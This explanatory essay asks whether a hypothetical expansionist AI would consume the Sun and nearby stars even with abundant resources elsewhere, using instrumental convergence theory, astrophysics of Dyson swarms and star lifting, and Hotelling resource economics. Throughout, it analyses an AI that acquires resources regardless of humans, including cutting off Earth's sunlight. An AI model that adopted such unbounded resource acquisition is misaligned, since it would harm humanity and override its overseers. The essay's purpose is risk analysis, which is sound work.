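# Would unlimited resources elsewhere in the universe stop an expansionist AI from using up the local stars?

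## What do "using up local stars" and "unlimited resources" mean?

The question is whether an AI that kept expanding would still consume the Sun if there were endless matter and energy elsewhere in the universe. This AI is hypothetical, since no existing system could enclose the Sun or take it apart. An expansionist AI is an AI system, or a group of them, that keeps acquiring matter and energy because having more helps it achieve its goals. The local stars are the Sun and the stars within a few tens of light-years of the Sun.

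Some people treat abundance as a reason not to worry about AI. They claim, for example, that machines far more intelligent than humans would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* responds to that claim. The essay is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. Whether abundance is a good reason not to worry depends on what such a machine would want from a star, and on what "unlimited" means.

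### Why more resources would serve most goals

People expect an AI to have a use for the Sun because of a general argument about goals. Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently powerful AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracted the tendency. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones because the same means are useful for many ends. For example, a machine built to prove theorems and a machine built to make paperclips could both use more computers, more spare parts and more protection against accidents. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom found the word misleading because an agent can pursue an instrumental goal without feeling an urge to, as people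 do when they file tax returns.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a small mathematical model. Their universe consists of n regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions require resources and some yield them. The agent scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores,

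U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

and it follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's score stays the same whatever happens there. Suppose, then, that some plan in an indifferent region pays for itself, as solar panels eventually repay the energy that went into making them. Suppose also that the resources it yields would let the agent do better in the other regions than it could do without them. Under those two conditions every optimal plan takes resources from the indifferent region. The result survives a mild preference about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's own state could matter to the agent.

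A toy universe made of bits illustrates this. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, and use one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 in a region it cares about. If those regions start with enough 0s, the agent burns every bit, or all but one, in the region it doesn't care about.

The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that they will look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro persuasive. They are useful because they make explicit the condition that the local resources must add something to what the agent could achieve with everything else. That condition is easy to meet when supplies are finite and the goal has no ceiling. But the model assumes finite sets, so it does not directly cover a universe with an endless supply.

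Several people, some of them listed by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, reject the premise or the conclusions that others draw from it. Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would necessarily become ethical, since cooperation and trade also serve almost any goal. In 2015, Pinker and Pagel each saw no reason to expect AI systems to work against human values. Tipler argued the same year that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, objected to the whole idea of a goal-seeking machine for which the end justifies any means.

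The model is also limited because it describes a perfect maximiser of a fixed utility function, while any real system would have to rely on approximations. An agent might also run out of uses for more resources if its goal is bounded, meaning that the goal's value approaches or reaches a ceiling as resources grow. The premise is therefore about one kind of AI, and nobody has shown that future systems must be of that kind.

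### Three uses of a star

An AI could use a star by collecting its light, removing its matter, or converting its mass into machines or energy. These methods differ greatly in what they yield and what they leave behind.

Collecting a star's light does not harm the star. The usual proposal is a Dyson swarm, a large number of orbiting collectors that together capture most of a star's light. In *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, Harry (2026) describes one way to build it. Machines mine Mercury, make collectors from the metal and launch them into orbit around the Sun, using energy from the first collectors to build more. He estimates that construction could take only decades, but warns that a swarm may be infeasible to maintain over long periods because the collectors need constant guidance to avoid a cascade of collisions.

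The flow of energy on offer is very large. The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) sets the Sun's nominal output at 3.828 × 10^26 watts. Earth receives almost none of this. Sunlight spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, about 6,378 kilometres. The share that reaches Earth is therefore

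πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10,

or roughly one part in 2.2 billion, which comes to about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. A swarm that left a gap for Earth would forgo that fraction of the Sun's light. A swarm with no gap would cut off Earth's sunlight while leaving the Sun itself intact, so a star can be "used up" from the standpoint of its planets long before it is used up as a physical object.

The flow will last for about five billion more years. In *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited*, Schröder and Smith (2008) estimate that the Sun is 4.58 billion years old and that its main sequence, the long phase in which it burns hydrogen in its core, will end at about 10 billion, which leaves 5.4 billion years. Harry's simulation gives 4.7 billion. In Schröder and Smith's model, the Sun's output rises by about 10 percent over the next billion years and is 84 percent above today's level at the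 end of the main sequence. The Sun then swells into a red giant and finally shrinks to a white dwarf.

Star lifting means removing matter from a star, possibly to store it or use it elsewhere. David Criswell popularised the idea in 1985. In one version, the collectors of a Dyson swarm focus sunlight on a small patch of the Sun's surface until the gas there moves fast enough to escape. The minimum energy required is the energy needed to overcome the Sun's gravity. For carrying a kilogram from the surface to a great distance, *Lazarus Stars* (Scoggins and Kipping, 2022) uses the standard expression GM/R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass and R here the Sun's radius. The result is about 1.9 × 10^11 joules. Practical methods could take far more energy. For a method that drives gas off the Sun with lasers, the paper cites an estimate a hundred times higher.

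The Sun's entire present output could lift away a mass equal to the Sun's in about 30 million years using the minimum energy per kilogram, or in about 3 billion years using the energy that lasers would need. Both figures are rough, since the output and the energy needed per kilogram would change as the star shrank.

Star lifting can also be a way of making a star last. A lighter star has less pressure in its core and burns its hydrogen more slowly. Scoggins and Kipping calculate that removing about 2 × 10^19 kilograms a year, starting now, would lengthen the Sun's main sequence by 6 billion years if the gas left the Solar System and by 10 billion if it stayed inside Earth's orbit. (The difference arises because Earth drifts outward when the mass inside its orbit falls, so that a slower rate of removal is enough to keep its sunlight constant.)

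Harry finds a much smaller benefit. In his simulation, removing 5 × 10^19 kilograms a year, about 13 percent of the Sun's mass in all, postpones the end of the main sequence only from 4.7 to 5.1 billion years from now. His lower figure is more credible because he tracked the Sun's own core as the mass came off. Scoggins and Kipping instead interpolated between models of ordinary stars of various masses, and they acknowledge that the core of a lifted Sun would differ in composition from the core of a star that had always had that mass. In both studies, the removed gas is unburned fuel.

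The Sun's largest resource is its mass. Dividing the solar mass parameter in the International Astronomical Union resolution by the gravitational constant gives 1.99 × 10^30 kilograms. That is more than 99.8 percent of all the mass in the Solar System, according to HyperPhysics' *Sun*, a page of a university reference site. By Einstein's relation E = mc², this mass is equivalent to about 1.8 × 10^47 joules. The Sun would take nearly 15 trillion years to radiate that much energy at its present rate. An AI that collected all the Sun's light for the rest of its time on the main sequence would get only about 0.05 percent of that energy, even allowing for the Sun's rise in brightness.

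It is uncertain how much of the remainder anyone could extract, because nobody knows how to convert ordinary matter completely into usable energy on a large scale. Fusion releases a small part of the mass-energy. Harry considers one sequence of reactions that turns helium and hydrogen into nitrogen and yields 1.3 × 10^14 joules per kilogram. That is about 0.14 percent of the mass-energy, but some 700 times the minimum energy needed to lift the kilogram.

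An AI might instead want the matter as building material. Most of the Sun is hydrogen and helium, which are of little use for making solid machines. For the share of heavier elements, Schröder and Smith adopt 1.88 percent and mention a disputed lower value of 1.22 percent. Even the lower value is roughly 4,000 times the mass of Earth.

### Four senses of "unlimited elsewhere"

A person who calls the resources elsewhere unlimited could mean any of four things.

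1. Endless but beyond reach. The universe might contain infinitely many galaxies while its expansion carries all but a finite number of them past the cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing sent from here can ever arrive. An agent in such a universe could be certain that the galaxies exist and still never obtain a gram from most of them.

2. Endless and reachable, but only at finite speed. Imagine an infinite universe without that horizon, with stars scattered evenly through it and probes leaving in every direction at a fixed speed v. After t years the probes have covered a sphere of volume (4/3)π(vt)³. The total number of stars within reach grows as t³ and the number of new ones each year as t², so that doubling the time multiplies the total by eight. Every star comes within reach eventually, but on any given date the agent has reached only finitely many.

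3. Endless and available at once. Suppose that an AI discovered some unknown physics that allowed a machine anywhere to draw any quantity of energy or matter without waiting. Physicists know of no such source. The case is useful all the same, because it removes both distance and delay.

4. Finite but more than the agent can use. An AI whose goal called for 5 gigawatts, and no more, would find about 77 quadrillion times that amount coming from the Sun alone. The supply has a limit, but the limit would never affect anything the agent did.

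Cosmology can help to decide between senses 1 and 2. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom describes a universe of sense 1. He expects the resources that an expanding civilisation gains each year to rise unevenly at first, as it fills planetary systems and then galaxies, and finally to fall to zero as the accelerating expansion of the universe makes further settlement impossible. He also considers an agent that values later resources less than present ones and whose growth is limited only by the speed of light, as in sense 2. He concludes that this agent would have no reason to stop expanding at some late date, because its discounting reduces the present value of both a future probe's gains and the resources needed to send it.

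Sense 4 is hard to satisfy because it depends on the agent's goal as well as on the size of the supply. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants to make just 32 paperclips. A desk drawer might hold more than enough wire to make them, but the AI could then spend further resources on repeatedly checking that there really were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the AI would have no reason to stop if checking didn't require it to give up anything it valued.

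The claim that prompted MIRI's essay is based on the size of the Solar System or the galaxy. Both are finite, so the endless supply described in senses 1 to 3 doesn't apply. For the claim to hold, either the AI's goal would have to leave it with energy to spare, as in sense 4, or the AI would have to lose more than it gained by taking Earth's share.

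## Why start with the Sun, and how much of it does expansion need?

An AI that begins on Earth would start its expansion with the Sun, because it can't use another star until it has spent the energy to get there. The Sun is eight light-minutes away, while the next star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light-years away, so a machine travelling at half the speed of light would take eight and a half years to reach it. Until then, the energy for every probe has to come from the Solar System. But expansion need not use up the Sun, because sending probes takes very little energy compared with what the Sun radiates.

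### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what a civilisation would need to send self-copying machines to every galaxy it could ever reach. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. If humans could soon launch such a project, aliens in millions of other galaxies could have launched one long ago and arrived here by now.

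Much of the technology in the paper does not exist, so Armstrong and Sandberg rely on two broad assumptions. The first is that people will eventually be able to do deliberately whatever happens in nature, including making things that reproduce and things that think. The second is that machines can take over any task people can perform.

The plan begins with Mercury. Machines there start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use a tenth of the energy to throw rock into space, which takes about 9 million joules per kilogram. Most of the remaining energy goes into refining the rock. Half of the material is good enough for collectors, each collector delivers a third of the energy that falls on it, and rock takes five years to become working collectors in orbit. On these assumptions, one square kilometre of collector lifts enough material in a year for more than 130 square kilometres of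 new collector, so growth is very fast despite the five-year lag. The machines finish taking Mercury apart after 31 years, removing most of the planet in the last four.

The result is a Dyson swarm at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere of that size, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback loop works, because exponential growth makes up for most errors. This holds for the efficiencies, but much less for the time machines need to make more machines. Robert Freitas's 1980 design for a self-replicating probe, which they use as a cautious upper limit on size, would have needed 500 years to copy itself. The 31-year figure therefore depends mainly on full automation, which nobody has demonstrated starting from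 raw rock.

Once the swarm is running, it powers electromagnetic guns or lasers that launch the probes. Each probe carries a replicator, which builds everything else on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on a 30-gram replicator, partly by comparison with an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a large structure using sunlight. They repeat the calculation for a replicator of 500 tonnes, the mass of Freitas's design.

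Because the launcher stays at home, a probe needs fuel only to stop. The relativistic rocket equation gives the amount:

m₀ / m₁ = exp[(c / w) · artanh(v / c)],

where m₀ is the probe's mass before braking, m₁ its mass afterwards, v its speed, c the speed of light and w the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust. For a fusion rocket, w is about 8 percent of the speed of light. Stopping a 30-gram replicator from 80 percent of the speed of light then takes a probe of about 14 tonnes, which they round up to 15. From 99 percent, it would take more than a billion tonnes. This is why the different rockets have different launch speeds in the table below, which shows how long the Sun would have to shine to power each launch.

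| Method of braking | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass with 30-gram replicator | Galaxies in range | Sunlight needed, 30-gram replicators | Sunlight needed, 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
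| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The last row applies to very distant galaxies, where the expansion of the universe would provide most of the braking. All the times assume a swarm that captures only a third of the Sun's output and a launcher that wastes half the energy it receives. They also include spares, with two probes sent to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest. On arrival, each replicator would build its own swarm and launch probes to the stars of its new galaxy, so two or three rounds would be enough to reach every star within range.

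The six hours in the paper's title come from the fusion case. The Sun has about five billion years left on the main sequence, or 4.4 × 10^13 hours, so that launch would use about one part in 10^13 of its remaining output. Even the case that needs the most energy, at 11,400 years, would take about two millionths of the time left. An AI would not need the whole swarm either, since one percent of it could launch the fusion probes in 25 days.

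The weakest assumptions, by Armstrong and Sandberg's own account, concern rocket efficiency and dust. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a speck of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to survive is

exp(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the number of dangerous specks per unit volume. They get about 31 for the fastest probes and round it up to 40. Because the formula is exponential, ten times as much dust would raise the number to about 7 × 10^14 probes per galaxy. Launching that many antimatter probes would take nearly five billion years of sunlight, or almost everything the Sun has left. An AI in that position would presumably shield its probes or send them more slowly.

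Armstrong and Sandberg also assume, optimistically, that a probe can pack itself into a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts. A 15-tonne probe of solid iron would have to be about 19 kilometres long to be that thin. A wider one would meet far more dust and would need the shielding that they leave out of the design. The estimate of six hours of sunlight is therefore for a design that still has a serious gap. However, launching could take a million times as much energy and still use less than a millionth of the Sun's remaining light.

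### Would faster probes need more of the Sun?

An AI might want to spend more than the minimum, since faster probes arrive sooner and reach farther. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, worked out how much speed a given stock of matter can buy. Suppose that a civilisation can turn mass into energy perfectly. It has a mass R, makes probes from a fraction f of it, and converts the rest into energy to launch them. The energy of the moving probes must equal the energy available:

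(γ − 1) f R c² = (1 − f) R c².

Here γ is the Lorentz factor, the ratio of a moving object's total energy to its energy at rest. The equation simplifies to γ = 1/f, so the speed is

v = c √(1 − f²).

Converting half the stock into launch energy gives probes 87 percent of the speed of light, converting 90 percent gives 99.5 percent, and converting 99 percent gives 99.995 percent. Going from 90 to 99 percent takes about 11 times as much energy per probe and raises the speed by only half a percent. Over a billion light-years that would still save about five million years, if we ignore the expansion of space, so a patient AI could think it worthwhile.

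Physical damage limits how fast a probe can travel. Gas between the stars strikes a fast probe like a beam of protons and heats it. Sandberg estimates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12, while a thin cylinder one metre long could go up to about 96. Dust may reduce the maximum speed further. Beyond such speeds, extra energy helps only if it also provides heavier shields or more spares.

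He also considers a plan in which distant probes travel faster than nearby ones, so that all of them arrive at the same time. If the farthest probes approach the speed of light, about 27 percent of the stock can go into making probes, which corresponds to a γ of 3.7. With the mass of one solar system, a civilisation could then send about 5.4 × 10^7 kilograms, or 54,000 tonnes, towards each of the 10^22 stars in the reachable universe, the region that something leaving now at nearly the speed of light could ever arrive at. (The paper prints a figure ten times smaller, but this is what its own inputs give.)

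A 30-gram replicator needs far less than that. With an ideal rocket for braking, the whole probe would weigh about 220 grams at a γ of 3.7. Sending one such probe directly to every reachable star would take about 44,000 years of the Sun's output at perfect efficiency, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of its remaining output. Real losses would raise the energy needed, but Armstrong and Sandberg need only one successful probe per galaxy, not one per star.

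It may also be better to collect fuel along the way than to use more of it at home. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched at half the speed of light can reach galaxies now about 4 billion light-years away. If it stops every billion years and uses local material to relaunch, its range grows to about 7.5 billion light-years.

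Sandberg concludes that powering the expansion would use only a very small part of the reachable resources. He sees two situations where it would make sense to put unlimited resources into probes: getting through dust by sheer numbers, and racing a rival when both sides have reached the maximum speed.

That conclusion applies to the reachable universe as a whole and gives no particular reason to expect the local stars to be spared. Sandberg finds that even without a competitor, it is rational to gather nearby resources first and then launch towards distant targets at higher speed, so his strategy would use the nearest matter first. If the AI wanted more than the Solar System could supply, it could use up every star within a few tens of light-years and still have consumed a negligible share of what it could eventually reach.

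### Half the Sun in 10,000 years

An AI would therefore have little reason to exhaust a star just to launch probes, but it might want the Sun's matter for machines at home. Taylor, a former research fellow at MIRI, argued in *On Eating the Sun* (2025) that advanced AI would put at least half of the Sun's mass-energy to this use, probably within 10,000 years.

She begins with a limit on computing. The physicist Seth Lloyd imagined the best possible computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its maximum number of calculations per second is proportional to its energy, nearly all of which is contained in its mass. A similar limit applies to memory. The computer need not use up the energy, because in principle reversible computing allows calculations that dissipate very little. In this view, mass is valuable mainly as material for computers, and the Sun contains almost all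 the mass within four light-years.

The date comes from a looser argument about technology. People rarely lose important inventions, and new inventions help them make others, so progress has sped up. Taylor expects a period in which AI makes discoveries very quickly and needs enormous amounts of computation to do so. The Earth's mass would probably be enough for an AI to work out how to take the Sun apart, and the Sun's mass would then be available for harder problems.

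Taylor considers two ways the period could go. In the coordinated case, the AI systems act as a single agent that plans far ahead. Taylor thinks this agent would convert the Sun into machines even if it were careful about decisions that are hard to reverse, because it could turn those machines into other machines later. In the uncoordinated case, many agents compete for resources and control. Having more machines gives each an advantage, so any agent that left the Sun alone would fall behind. This case may eventually turn into the coordinated one, if a single agent wins or the strongest competitors begin to cooperate.

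The argument for speed is stronger in the uncoordinated case, since a competitor that waits may lose. In the coordinated case, nobody would take the Sun from an agent that waited, so it would need another reason to hurry. Taylor mentions that delay would set back everything the agent might do elsewhere. The agent might also want to remove the Sun's hydrogen to stop it burning and store it for later. Neither reason explains a deadline of 10,000 years in particular, but Taylor calls the figure conservative because people who expect superintelligence soon often assume that it would do the job within a few years.

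Lloyd's limit is also only a loose guide to how much computing the Sun's matter could do, because it describes a perfect machine and nobody knows how to bring a kilogram of hydrogen anywhere near it. An AI could build ordinary solid computers only from the Sun's small share of heavier elements, and most of the material it removed would be gas.

The AI could fuse the hydrogen into heavier elements, but this would release a great deal of heat. Just the first stage, turning the hydrogen in half the Sun into helium, would release as much energy as the Sun now radiates in about 37 billion years. Doing that in 10,000 years would release energy at more than three million times the Sun's present rate. Taylor's claim avoids this problem because she counts fuel and energy sources, as well as computers, among the uses of the Sun's mass. On her timetable, most of the "eaten" Sun would probably be stored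 gas, and much less of it would be machinery.

### The energy needed to take the Sun apart

A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* objected that the Sun's gravity is too strong for anyone to dismantle it in 10,000 years. The commenter estimated that the Sun's gravitational binding energy, the energy needed to pull all its matter apart, equals about 20 million years of solar output, and noted that the Sun's own heat would supply part of it.

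The sum is worth doing in full. Let G be the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass and R its radius. The quantity GM²/R is then 3.8 × 10^41 joules. Because the Sun is much denser towards the centre, its binding energy is larger than this, by a factor of about 3/2 in a standard approximation. For a star in balance, the heat inside equals roughly half of the binding energy and helps to push the gas out. The energy that an AI would have to add is therefore

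½ × (3/2) × GM²/R ≈ 2.8 × 10^41 joules.

Dividing this energy by the Sun's output of 3.828 × 10^26 watts gives about 24 million years. The answer varies somewhat with the model of the Sun's interior, and 20 to 25 million years is a fair range. Removing only half of the Sun's mass would still require more than half of this energy.

An AI that relied on sunlight alone could not come close to meeting Taylor's date, even with a perfect swarm. Finishing the whole job in 10,000 years would require more than 2,000 times the Sun's present power output.

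That power could come from fusion. Turning a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about 6.3 × 10^14 joules, so the AI would have to fuse about 4.5 × 10^26 kilograms, which is 75 times the mass of the Earth but only about 0.03 percent of the Sun's hydrogen. Some of the fuel could come from the giant planets at the start. Harry estimates that they could supply 4.9 × 10^40 joules through the reactions he considers, about a sixth of the total. After that, the reactors could run on gas from the Sun. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen yields over 3,000 times the energy needed to lift a kilogram from the Sun's surface, so a process that wasted 99.9 percent of that yield would still produce more energy than the lifting used.

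The binding energy therefore doesn't prevent the Sun from being dismantled, but working faster would require larger radiators to shed the waste heat. Suppose the machinery gave off as much waste heat as it did useful work, and its radiators glowed at 1,000 kelvin. To finish in 10,000 years, the radiators would need the area of a sphere about 7.5 times as wide as the Earth's orbit. The surface of that sphere would lie between the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn. To finish in five years, they would need the area of a sphere about 11 times as wide as Neptune's orbit. A schedule of a few years is therefore much harder to believe than one of 10,000.

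One reader answered the objection by saying that a superintelligence would surely have enough new technology to dismantle the Sun in 10,000 years. Another replied that the whole argument depends on this claim and that the post barely defends it. The second reader also said that the AI would be consuming the Sun about a million times faster than fusion does now. That comparison makes the task look harder than it is, because pulling the Sun apart takes only about half a percent of the energy it will radiate during the rest of its main-sequence life. But the reader was right that the post gives no engineering reason for choosing 10,000 years over, say, 10 million. Other readers objected that humans should not or would not dismantle the Sun, which is a separate matter.

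### Star-lifting methods

We know the energy budget, but not whether anyone could get the gas out. The Sun loses a little matter through the solar wind, which Harry puts at 3 × 10^16 kilograms a year. Removing half the Sun in 10,000 years would mean lifting about 10^26 kilograms a year, which is nearly 17 Earth masses and more than three billion times the natural rate.

Most proposals for star lifting involve increasing the solar wind and guiding it. Lasers, microwaves or particle beams would heat parts of the Sun's atmosphere until gas streamed away. A ring of stations around the Sun's equator would exchange beams of charged particles, forming an electric current that would create a strong magnetic field. The field would steer the gas into two jets, one above each pole, where other machines could collect it.

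David Criswell suggested a way to do this without the extra heating. In his "huff-n-puff" version, non-orbiting stations switch off their current and fall towards the Sun, then switch it back on so that the magnetic field stops their fall. As it does so, the field squeezes the Sun's atmosphere and forces gas out at the poles. Several rings working in turn would make the flow steadier.

Another proposal places the ring over the poles and turns it faster than the Sun rotates, so its field sweeps up gas and flings it outward from the equator. The stations would need powerful rockets and a constant supply of propellant to keep turning. Readers of *On Eating the Sun* also suggested scooping up gas with strong magnetic fields, cooling most of it for storage and firing the rest back to balance the momentum. Another suggestion was to spin the Sun faster and faster until it came apart.

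Nobody has tested any of these methods or worked out in detail how to cool, sort and store the gas. The jets would be extremely thin by engineering standards and could stretch hundreds of times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Scoggins and Kipping set the engineering problems aside. At the rate they propose for prolonging the Sun's life, lifting would use about 0.03 percent of the Sun's output at the theoretical minimum and about 3 percent with lasers. Taylor's timetable requires gas to leave the Sun two million times faster than in Harry's simulation. At that rate, the Sun would no longer behave like the slowly shrinking star that Harry, Scoggins and Kipping describe.

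## Would unlimited supply elsewhere spare the local stars?

For an AI that always prefers more resources, a large supply elsewhere is no reason to leave the Sun alone, because the AI can use both. The supply elsewhere may still affect how soon the AI uses the Sun. In economic models of oil and similar resources, a cheap alternative often makes people use up a finite stock sooner, unless the alternative is so cheap that the stock is no longer worth extracting.

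### The net-yield test

Suppose an AI has, or expects to get, an amount W of energy from the rest of the universe. It could get a further amount B from a nearby star, but harvesting the star would use up an amount C. If the AI harvests the star, it ends up with W + B − C. If it leaves the star alone, it ends up with W. The difference is

(W + B − C) − W = B − C,

which doesn't depend on W. An agent that always prefers more will therefore harvest the star whenever B is greater than C, whether it owns one planet or a billion galaxies. This is the net-yield test.

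The Sun passes the test easily if the engineering works. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a solar collector near Mercury would take less than three days to collect the energy used to make it. Star lifting also passes easily, because fusing the gas would release far more energy than lifting it takes.

According to *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024), an expanding civilisation may eventually switch from using a star's light to using its mass if it can harvest the mass more efficiently. An AI's choice between the two depends on their relative efficiency, which the supply elsewhere doesn't change.

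If the AI's machines can copy themselves, a better star elsewhere affects which star it harvests first, but not whether it harvests the Sun. One objection is that C should include what the machines could have gained from their next best job, since they can't work in two places at once. An AI with only one machine might send it to a star that offered ten times the return and ignore the Sun. But after a few rounds of copying, the AI would have enough machines for both stars.

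*Life Versus Dark Energy* (Hooper, 2018) describes a civilisation that tries to get as much usable energy as it can. It expands quickly, encloses the stars it meets and uses their energy to push them back towards its centre before cosmic expansion puts them out of reach. Hooper estimates that this could increase its energy supply by a factor of several thousand. The civilisation gathers these distant stars in addition to the ones it started with.

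### What would break the test

The test assumes that the AI has a use for more energy, that it gives up only energy for the harvest, and that W is finite. It can fail if any of these assumptions is false.

An AI with a bounded goal might already have everything it can use. B would then be worth nothing to it, so even a small C would be a reason to leave the star alone.

Harvesting might also have a downside that extra energy can't make up for. The AI might have promised to leave the Sun alone, or might value life on Earth for its own sake. In that case, supply elsewhere can matter even if the AI's goal has no ceiling. Suppose the AI values resources by the natural logarithm of the number of stars it owns, so that each new star adds less than the one before. A second star adds about 0.7 to its score, but once it owns 10^22 stars, one more adds only about 10^-22. If taking a star also lowered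 the score by one millionth for moral or political reasons, the AI would still take the second star, but once it owned 10^22 it would leave the next one alone, because the penalty would far exceed the gain.

For an AI with a linear goal, each extra star adds the same value no matter how many the AI already has. Its decision therefore again doesn't depend on W, only on whether the non-resource downsides of taking the star outweigh the star's value.

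The test also fails if the supply is endless and available at once. W and W + B − C are then both infinite, so neither what the AI gains from a star nor what it uses up in harvesting it changes the total. The AI would be indifferent between harvesting the star and leaving it alone. Indifference is weak protection, because the AI might still remove the Sun if it were in the way of something the AI wanted to build.

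### Hotelling's rule and the backstop

The net-yield test doesn't give a date. For that, we can turn to the economics of exhaustible resources, which largely goes back to a 1931 article by Harold Hotelling.

The owner of an oil well can sell a barrel now and invest the money, or leave the oil in the ground and sell it later. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Optimal Extraction of Exhaustible Resources* gives a simple example. Oil sells for $100 today, the interest rate is 5 percent, and owners expect a price of $110 next year. Many would hold their oil back, which reduces today's supply and raises today's price until it reaches about $105. An owner who sells at that price and invests the money has about $110 a year later, the same as from waiting.

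The same reasoning applies to every pair of years, so the part of the price above the extraction cost must rise at the interest rate. If extraction is free, that part is the whole price. It is called the scarcity rent, and it exists because a barrel burned today is not available later.

The price can't rise forever if people have an alternative. Nordhaus (1973), in *The Allocation of Energy Resources*, introduced the term "backstop technology" for a substitute with a practically endless resource base. His example was nuclear power from breeder or fusion reactors, which would be plentiful but expensive. Nobody would pay more for oil than for the backstop, so the price of oil rises until it equals the backstop's cost, and the oil runs out at that moment. Let b be the cost of the backstop, z the cost of extraction, r the interest rate and T the date of the switch. The price at an earlier date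 t is then

p(t) = z + (b − z) · e^(−r(T − t)).

The second term is the scarcity rent. It is small today if the backstop is cheap, if the switch is far off, or, in most cases, if the interest rate is high. Nordhaus calculates that if today's rent is a tenth of the backstop's price, doubling the stock delays the switch enough to reduce the rent to a hundredth of that price.

### A worked example

Suppose that people use q = 10 − p units of a resource each year, where p is the price. The stock is 100 units, the interest rate is 5 percent, and extraction is free. The price path is then b · e^(−0.05(T − t)), and total use up to the switch must equal the stock:

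10T − (b / 0.05) · (1 − e^(−0.05T)) = 100.

Solving this for T gives how long the stock lasts. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with an extraction cost of 2 per unit.

| Cost of the backstop | Starting price, free extraction | Years the stock lasts, free extraction | Years the stock lasts, extraction cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.02 | 24.0 | 27.4 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 15.4 | 16.8 |
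| 3 | 1.58 | 12.8 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 10.8 | Never used |

At a price of 10 nobody buys anything, so a backstop that costs 10 has the same effect as no backstop. With free extraction, a cheaper backstop makes the stock run out sooner. Owners save a unit because it will be valuable later, and a cheap substitute reduces that future value. They therefore accept a lower price today, and people use more.

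The result depends on how people respond to price. In Nordhaus's own example, demand doesn't change with price, so the number of years the oil lasts is the stock divided by yearly demand. A cheaper backstop therefore lowers the rent on oil without making anyone use it faster.

The effect also depends on patience. With no discounting, the best plan without a backstop is to spread the stock ever more thinly over an unlimited future, but the stock would last only 20 years with a backstop at 5 and about 11 with one at 1. At a discount rate of 50 percent a year, it would last 12 years without a backstop and just over 10 with one at 1. A cheap backstop therefore makes the most difference to a patient agent, which would otherwise save the most.

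The last column shows when the effect reverses. As the cost of the backstop falls towards 2, the stock runs out sooner. With a backstop at 2.1, it would run out in 12.6 years. At 1.9, the backstop is cheaper than extraction, so nobody extracts anything. *On the empirical significance of the Hotelling rule* (2009) describes how extraction can also stop partway through a stock, when extracting more costs more than buyers will pay. The scarcity rent is then zero, and the rest stays in the ground.

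The evidence for Hotelling's rule in real markets is mixed. *Optimal Exploration of an Exhaustible Resource with Stochastic Discoveries* (2022) reports that forward-looking tests generally do not reject it, while tests on past prices do. The paper attributes the difference to exploration, since owners who might discover more of a resource can rationally accept prices that rise more slowly than interest.

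Khabarov, Smirnov and Obersteiner (2023) go further in *A note on the logical inconsistency of the Hotelling Rule*. They argue that the rule doesn't follow from the simple models economists use to derive it, and conclude that it should be treated as a separate assumption. The worked example, however, has a single planner and needs only a modest argument. If one more unit were worth more, after discounting, on one date than on another, the planner could do better by moving a unit to that date.

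### Are stars like oil?

Nobody seems to have applied this theory to stars, so doing so here is an extrapolation. The closest work on space resources deals with smaller questions. *A Techno-Economic Analysis of Asteroid Mining* (2018), for example, examines whether water and platinum from asteroids could be profitable compared with mining on Earth or launching supplies from it. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), a civilisation harvests the Sun's whole output before turning to other stars, but that order comes from a model of growing energy use, not from prices.

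The closest match in economics may be Heal's (1976) model in *The Relationship Between Price and Extraction Cost for a Resource*, which describes a resource that never runs out but comes in different grades. Extraction costs rise as people use up the better grades, then level off when they reach a backstop. Here the grades would be stars at increasing distances, with the Sun as the best one.

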